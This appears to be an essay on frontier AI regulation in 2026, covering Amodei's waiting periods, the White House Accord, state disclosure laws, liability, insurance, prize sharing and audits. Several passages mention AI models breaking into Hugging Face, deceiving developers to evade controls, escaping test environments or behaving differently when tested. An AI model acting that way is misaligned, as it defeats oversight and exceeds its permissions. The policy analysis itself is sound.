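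The November essay turns to legislation, and Stanton (2026) sets out its five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement and moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

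The speed limit is the most specific of these. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successor, which then builds its own, without people taking part or understanding the process. He does not object to companies using AI for small jobs such as writing code that filters training data, which they have done for years. To separate the two, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen this period substantially.

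### What the White House Accord asks for

Between the two essays, on 29 September, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of control:

| Layer | Task |
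|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and use, and stop them from hacking other systems |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the other three and make sure the company fixes the problems |

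The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, and an outside auditor need not have the access that Amodei wants for embedded evaluators.

The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, though it mentions that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

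The accord might still have some effect. A board that has promised to oversee safety will find it harder to claim later that nobody told it about a problem. But a company that ignores the accord faces only embarrassment, which may matter little if its rivals are about to overtake it.

### Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November Anthropic adopted its own waiting period, of 14 days between training each new frontier model and using it in research to improve later models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei recommends for everyone, although he says the company may lengthen its own.

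Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It will wait longer if its safety and security are not good enough by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reports that the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of those issues may have been trivial, but the figure is still evidence that the company used the time.

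Investors did not seem alarmed by the announcement. Anthropic's shares, listed earlier that month, were up about 8% in early trading that day. Share prices move for many reasons, but a rise would be unlikely if investors widely believed that the company would lose its position by waiting two weeks.

### How much time a wait would buy

The AI Futures Project has a computer model of how AI might speed up its own development. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how much waiting periods would delay two milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to study the arrival of superintelligence.

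| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The final milestone is delayed by more than 60 days because the wait applies again to each new model. The delay isn't much longer than that, since researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. As an invented example, suppose the old model lets a team do two days' work in one day, and the new model would let it do 2.4. During a 60-day wait, the team completes 120 days' work instead of 144. Once it has the new model, it can do the missing 24 days' work in ten days.

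These estimates are uncertain, and their agreement adds little confidence because they come from the same model. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, the longer wait would give researchers far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. This is Gould and Bostock's main objection.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. But customers may get the next model a full six weeks later. The delay is therefore a poor way to slow AI down, and its value depends mostly on the security work.

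### What a wait would cost

A law that made every American developer wait would leave their positions relative to one another roughly unchanged, but foreign developers would gain on all of them. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead over its closest rival at four to eight months, so a delay of 126 days could use up half of it or more. The actual loss should be smaller, because pacing would also slow China. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and less valuable research to steal.

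A 60-day wait would burden small firms more than large ones. A large developer with several models in progress could schedule them so that one is often finishing its wait, and could give its researchers other work in the meantime. A start-up with one model could do neither. The legal definition of a model of "significantly greater capabilities", the phrase in Amodei's proposal, matters even more. If regulators compare each model with its developer's previous one, a firm that is catching up might have to wait to use a model weaker than those its rivals already use. That would protect the leaders and add little safety. Comparing each model with the best in the industry would mainly make the leaders wait.

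Customers would lose less under Amodei's proposed waiting period than when a company holds back a model entirely. The wait covers only the use of a model to improve future ones, so the developer could sell it in the meantime if it had passed the required tests. Read literally, the rule would also bar customers from using the model for frontier AI research. The developer would have to detect and block such work, or a rival could buy access and use the model for that research before the developer was allowed to.

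The larger loss from a delay is that the benefits of the most advanced systems would arrive later. If a superintelligence prevented a tenth of the world's deaths from the day it arrived, a delay of 126 days would mean about 2.1 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. This comparison counts only people alive now and assumes an unrealistically quick medical benefit, both of which make the delay look worse.

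Whether the delay lowers the risk depends on what developers do during it. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a developer could use a new model only for safety testing during the wait. The wait would start when the developer sent an auditor a digital fingerprint of the exact version. It might last 10 days at first and later rise to 90, because some problems take time to appear, such as those that arise when many agents work together or one agent works on a long task.

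The developer could keep training the model during the wait. annawang rejects a ban on further training because it would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Training methods would also keep improving during the ban, so the next model might be a larger and more dangerous jump. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for example to counter a model that was already doing damage.

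One advantage of a fixed waiting period is that nobody has to agree on how safe a model is before the period ends. But the period is too long for a model that researchers can clear in a week and too short for one whose faults take six months to appear. It also provides no protection if tests find a serious fault and the developer may still use the model on day 61. Amodei's proposal to let the government block a model would fill that gap.

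### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the danger from AI. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without that measurement. A risk ceiling limits the monthly chance of a catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A development deadline limits how many months late any AI milestone may arrive, so that a rival doesn't overtake the leading developer.

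Monthly risks add up over time. If the total hazard is the sum of all the monthly rates, then

**chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total hazard)**

The AI Futures Project has suggested limiting each company's risk of causing a catastrophe to 1% a month. A company at that limit for a year would have an 11% chance of causing one. If five companies ran independent risks at the limit, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe that year would be 45%.

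Gan's numerical scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly everything arrives 18 months later, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. The deadline is 12 months after that, because a rival would supposedly need that long to catch up with a leader that had stopped. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. If the developer puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.

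Those figures assume a particular productivity of safety research. The minimum time changes in proportion:

| Productivity of safety research, compared with the assumed value | Minimum time to meet the ceiling | Possible within 30 months? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 months | Yes |
| 57% | 30 months | Only if building the model took no computing power |
| 40% | 43 months | No, at least 13 months late |
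| 25% | 69 months | No, at least 39 months late |

Below 57%, no rule can guarantee both the risk ceiling and the deadline, so a regulator must accept either more risk or a longer delay. A waiting period is more like a deadline, because it lasts 60 days whether or not researchers learn anything. It makes the delay predictable but doesn't guarantee that the risk stays under the ceiling.

Gan also finds a plan that keeps both promises as long as safety research is productive enough. The plan requires at most 21% more productivity than the minimum any plan would need. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then does the development it would have done at full speed. Starting late is less of a setback because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A company that starts a year late has four times as much, so it can do the work that originally needed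 half its computing power with an eighth, and use the rest for more safety research.

At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers have no service for the first two years, but they lose only 13% of the value of AI services over five years because the services are worth much more later. A company with no revenue for two years might not be able to pay for the extra computing power that the plan assumes. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, another version of the plan needs only 7.5 months of preparation, and customers lose 4.1%.

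A slowdown can also increase risk. Gan separates the danger of operating today's model, which grows with each month of use, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance. Slowing down spreads the same advance over more months, so it adds to the first danger without reducing the second. If a model already in use has a 0.5% monthly chance of causing a catastrophe, a year's pause adds a risk of about 6%. The pause is worthwhile only if research done during that year reduces the risk from later models by more than that.

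Timing involves a similar tradeoff. Research done later may be more productive because there are better models to study, which is part of Bostrom's argument for a short pause just before launch. But a late pause cannot undo harm from earlier models.

The scenario's numbers, including the 75%, are the AI Futures Project's judgments. To enforce the ceiling, outside assessors would have to estimate the monthly chance of an event that has never happened. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier to check because inspectors can count chips. Amodei prefers to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety, and someone would have to judge whether the improvements were sufficient.

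### The dispute over pacing

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. The two disagree mainly about how many years of safety research are needed, a quantity missing from Gan's model. If a year or two is enough, careful national rules might provide the time, but ten years would require an international agreement.

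Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that good safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts they will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that Anthropic speeds up the whole industry to lead it towards safety standards he considers "woefully inadequate".

Many opponents of pacing worry more about China. Amodei proposes slowing China as well, by blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting American models from theft and copying. Mowshowitz thinks America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. This reply is more convincing for a four-month delay than for a two-year one, and it depends on export controls working well for the whole period.

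Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks governments will probably try to slow AI once more incidents or faster progress alarm them. He prefers pacing to a pause because society could adjust the speed of AI progress to how well it was coping. But he complains that nobody has settled how pacing would work, so opponents attack plans nobody has proposed and supporters promise benefits that may never appear. Unless the details are worked out in advance, politicians may rush into a badly designed version. The improvised order against Fable 5 showed how that can happen.

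Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that the government cannot block models through arbitrary, secret decisions. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models, but he expects its judgments to be disputed under any procedure because the science of measuring AI risk is too immature to settle them. He would still rather leave the decision to the government than to companies weighing the risks of their own products.

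The strongest reason for a law is that one company can undo the others' caution. Amodei, whose own company's 14-day wait is a form of self-regulation, wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes, and that Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto.

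## Rules meant to reward safety: disclosure, liability, prizes and insurance

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) that require developers of frontier models to disclose how they handle serious risks. The laws don't require developers to wait or get permission before releasing a model. Other proposals would change how much developers gain by being careful. Developers might have to pay for harm, buy insurance or share the gains from the AI race, or they might get cheap computing power or legal protection for doing safety work.

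### Three state laws

The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and fines.

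| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

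New York and Illinois also bar a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state until it files a statement naming its owners and contacts. This is closer to registering a business than to getting a licence, because no official judges the model. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, then cut them by 90% to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

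Illinois went furthest by requiring audits. California had considered requiring them from 2030, but legislators removed that and other requirements to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents, may not have a financial interest in the developer, and must be paid the same whatever it finds. But the audit covers only whether the company has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year while releasing dangerous models.

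The developer also chooses its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose clients. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require a federal watchdog to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of AI companies, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### What has changed since January

There is little evidence yet of what SB 53 costs companies. The cost is probably low, because the largest developers were publishing frameworks before any law required them to, as New York's legislators acknowledged in their own act. A developer can also meet some of the duties with the safety report it already publishes with each model.

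For the same reason, the law probably changed little at companies that were already publishing frameworks. Its main addition is that developers can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which also gives them a reason to promise less. In late February, nearly two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It cited competition, but a company rewriting its framework today would also have a legal reason to weaken it. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 yields only "disclosure of intentions" and does not verify that companies are safe.

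The first dispute over a framework came in February, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own commitments by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

A larger gap appeared in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and no disclosure rule applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. New York and Illinois have not closed it. Their laws require developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in hurt nobody. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable. This would give officials earlier warnings, though they might also receive many reports of harmless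 escapes from test environments.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, although it had lobbied against the law a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives, and the request could be good policy whichever was stronger.

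California has since relied on investigation and the courts. In September it served OpenAI with a subpoena while monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI, accusing the company of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state also says OpenAI stonewalled its investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). No court has ruled on these allegations yet. None of these episodes shows a developer changing a model or delaying its release because of SB 53.

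### Making developers pay for harm

Developers can satisfy a disclosure law by producing good documents, but liability, the duty to pay for harm they cause, gives them a reason to avoid causing it.

Suppose releasing a model early would earn a firm 100, with a 1% chance of causing 50,000 in harm. The expected harm is 500, which is more than the gain, so the release would be bad for society. A firm with no liability would release the model anyway and gain 100. A firm that would go bankrupt after paying 5,000 would also release it, because it would expect to pay only 50 and so gain 50. A firm that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose 400, so it would wait.

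Now suppose that safety work costing 60 would cut the chance of harm to 0.05%. The firm has a new option:

| Most the firm can pay | Expected gain without the safety work | Expected gain with it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | Release without the work |
| 5,000 | 50 | 37.5 | Release without the work |
| 50,000 | −400 | 15 | Do the work, then release |

The firm with 5,000 skips the work because it would reduce the firm's expected payments by only 47.5. Full liability makes the work worthwhile, and the public gets a safer model instead of no model.

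Good paperwork is less likely to protect a company from liability than to get it through an audit, because courts look at actual injuries. But victims have to prove that the AI caused their losses, and a company can limit what it would have to pay by putting a risky product in a subsidiary with few assets. Full liability can also restrict too much. Suppose no safety work were available and early release would give users an extra 450 in benefits that the firm could not charge for. Society would gain 50 on average from early release, but the firm would still wait.

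Ordinary injury law already applies to AI companies, as the lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides show. The New York and Illinois laws do not give injured people a new right to sue.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could make the firm with 5,000 behave like the firm with 50,000 by requiring it to insure against the whole loss. Before its own costs, the insurer would have to charge at least 500 for a release without the safety work and at least 25 for one with it. The lower premium would lead the firm to do the work, even though it could not pay for a disaster itself.

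The insurer measures safety by inspecting the firm and estimating its risk. It has reason to be accurate because it loses money if it charges too little. But it has few past AI accidents to learn from, and developers know their systems better than any insurer does. If the insurer cannot tell whether the firm has done the safety work, it may charge 500 either way. The careful firm would then have no reason to do the work or to release its model.

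Disasters that strike many customers at once are harder to insure. An insurer with 100 such clients, each paying 500 a year, would collect 50,000 a year. If their risks were independent, it would expect one claim of 50,000 a year. If all 100 relied on the same flawed model, it might have no claims for decades and then owe 5 million in a single year. That could bankrupt the insurer too, and no insurance can pay out after human extinction.

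The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since the 1950s. They must also contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. These requirements better protect victims of a moderate accident. But federal law caps operators' total liability at about $16 billion, so they would pay only part of the damage from a much larger accident and have less reason to prevent one.

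Catastrophe bonds can raise more money than an ordinary insurer has. Investors provide the money and lose it if a specified event occurs. The bonds spread the loss, but they give a developer a reason to be careful only if investors demand higher interest from riskier companies.

### Sharing the winner's prize

When rivals compete, even a very large potential loss can fail to deter them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan 2026, first circulated in December 2025) models two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy AGI. The winner takes nearly everything, but an unsafe system harms both sides equally.

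As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 300 to whoever deploys it first and costs 80 to deploy. It has a 20% chance of being unsafe, which would cost each side 1,000. One side's expected results are:

| | If it deploys first | If its rival deploys first | If nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AGI costs each side 1,000 | −40 | −200 | 0 |
| Unsafe AGI costs each side 2,000 | −240 | −400 | 0 |

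In both rows, going first is better than going second by 160. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this difference, because both sides suffer the disaster whoever deploys. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range in which a side would rather go first than second even though it expects to lose by deploying. In the first row, it covers prizes between 100 and 350. The two sides together gain from deployment only if the prize exceeds 600.

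Tan's first remedy is a deposit that a developer would make before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the formulas, the penalty has to be twice the harm to one side, or 2,000 in the example. It has to be that large because the developer's own loss cancels out when it compares its options, and it never counted its rival's loss.

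That figure is for a rule under which the developer pays only if its AI turns out to be unsafe. In the text, Tan describes a stricter rule, under which any deployment without a certificate forfeits the money. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 400 would be enough. As Tan acknowledges, no developer could post either amount for a global catastrophe, so deposits are better suited to disasters that society would survive. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments.

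The other remedy is to give the loser part of the prize, so that coming second is less frightening. If π is the chance that AGI is safe, D the harm to each side and I the cost of deploying, the share needed is

**loser's share = (1 − π) × D ÷ (I + 2 × (1 − π) × D)**

In the example this is 42%. Combining the remedies makes both less extreme:

| Loser's share of the prize | Penalty needed if the AI is unsafe |
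|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 |
| 20% | 1,040 |
| 30% | 560 |
| 42% | 0 |

These remedies depend on enforcement. If AGI gave one country decisive power over the other, as the model assumes, nobody could make the winner hand over 42% of the gains. The deposit requires a certifier that both sides trust, and a country might forfeit it in return for dominance. Sharing may work better between companies in one country, where courts can enforce a contract. Tan refers to the "windfall clause", a 2020 proposal for companies to commit in advance to sharing extraordinary profits. In a related arrangement, OpenAI once capped investors' returns, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent, but it removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring.

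The argument also assumes the rival will deploy if this side does not. In the example, both sides would do best if nobody deployed, so a reliable agreement to wait could be enough. Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both sides are far from AGI. But near the end, a side that saw its rival about to succeed might rush out an unsafe system.

Because the risks are so uncertain, Tan would accept a share above the calculated one, which would delay AGI for longer than is optimal in the model. The paper describes the cost of such a delay as "recoverable and finite". That is true of lost income, but the deaths of people waiting for a treatment cannot be reversed.

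### A smaller reward for being first

Companies can race for commercial leadership without expecting world domination. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers competing for a commercial prize. The race uses the same scenario as Gan's study of risk ceilings and ends when AI surpasses top human experts. In the baseline, the prize for commercial leadership makes up half of the industry's value at the end of the race, and a one-year lead multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

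| | Computing power used to advance capabilities | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Every company raises safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power | 75% | 16 months | 54% |
| Prize is a quarter of the industry's value | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Being first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One limit on all companies, set to maximise their joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

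The second row shows that rules rewarding only safety effort lose part of their benefit, because companies race faster once safety research has made speed less dangerous. Gan concludes that the White House Accord's audits could reduce risk but would not slow the race, because companies would still gain as much by speeding up.

Gan does not propose a way to shrink the prize. A tax on the leader's profits or an agreement to share them might shrink it, although competition law could block such an agreement. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the pace in the last row. But foreign rivals could use the discoveries too.

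The percentages depend on an assumed baseline risk of 75% and on a reward for speed that Gan set to make the companies race at the assumed pace. If the baseline risk is 25%, the reward for being first accounts for less of the gap between the race and the common limit. The model also leaves out what customers lose while they wait. Halving the prize's share delays the most advanced AI by 11 months, so a government that reduced the prize would have to count that delay as a loss.

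### Cheaper computing power for safety work

A government could reward careful developers with cheap or free computing power. The usual measure of care would be how much computing power a company devotes to safety research, but a company can meet a target for this without becoming any safer. Suppose it has 100 units and uses 5 for safety. If the government gives it 5 more for safety, the company can move its own 5 to making models more capable. It still uses only 5 units for safety, and the subsidy has paid for faster development.

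The government could avoid this by paying only for safety research above a company's previous level, but companies might then relabel other work as safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) points out that inspectors can measure computing power but would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that some genuine safety research also advances capabilities.

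The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model a race in which developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In their model, subsidising a developer usually makes the race safer if that developer is much more concerned about safety than its rivals, but often makes it more dangerous if the developer is only somewhat more concerned.

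The benefit could be large if the extra computing power goes to safety. In Gan's scenario, moving it from customers to safety research, mostly early in the race, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of the services they would normally receive during the race. A subsidy could pass that cost to taxpayers. But the estimate assumes that capability research stays on its original schedule, and Gan's other paper suggests that competing companies would speed up.

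Nobody has tried the full idea. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to four years of research on controlling superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. SB 53 sets up a consortium to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The cluster could help outside researchers check companies' claims, but it does not reward developers for being careful.

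### Legal protection after an audit

Some proposals would protect a developer from certain lawsuits if it passed an independent safety audit. This legal certainty could encourage companies to release useful products they would otherwise hold back for fear of being sued.

In the liability example, suppose that an audit costs 10 and that passing it removes all liability. A firm that would otherwise be liable for all the harm now earns 30 if it does the safety work and passes, compared with 15 without the scheme. If it skips the work and still passes, it earns 90. The protection is worth 25 to the careful firm and 500 to the careless one, because the careless firm would otherwise face much more liability. If a firm that fails has to wait, the audit must catch more than 60% of careless firms to make doing the safety work more profitable than skipping it.

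Real audits may not be that good. An auditor might check that a company ran the required tests without noticing that the model behaved differently during them. Victims would also go uncompensated for any harm that an audited product caused. A narrower protection could leave compensation in place and remove only punitive damages, which courts add to punish a wrongdoer.

Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programme follows a recognised standard. Connecticut adopted a narrower version in 2021. Security standards draw on long experience of breaches, whereas frontier AI has few agreed tests. Illinois's AI audit law gives developers no such protection, because complying with it does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

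### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a larger role for private companies than Ball's plan, in which private auditors would not write rules. A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

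The scheme rewards regulators that meet the government's targets at a low cost to their clients. It could reduce over-restriction, since a regulator that demanded pointless tests would lose business. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator instead of the most efficient one. The government would have to notice this and withdraw that regulator's licence, which would be difficult if the regulator supervised most of the industry.

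The government could judge a regulator by how often its clients cause harm, but only if the harm is frequent. A regulator whose clients' robotaxis crashed too often would soon have a bad record. With rare catastrophes, even a bad regulator could have a clean record for years. If one regulator's clients together had a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and another's had a 0.1% chance, the more dangerous group would still have a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. The government would have to rely on near misses and test results instead, which clients could hide or manipulate.

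No government has set up such a market for frontier AI. Lawyers in England and Wales work under a related system, in which a public board oversees several regulators and some firms can choose between them. Clients complain about bad lawyers often enough for the board to spot a weak regulator, but a weak regulator of frontier AI might have a clean record until the first disaster.
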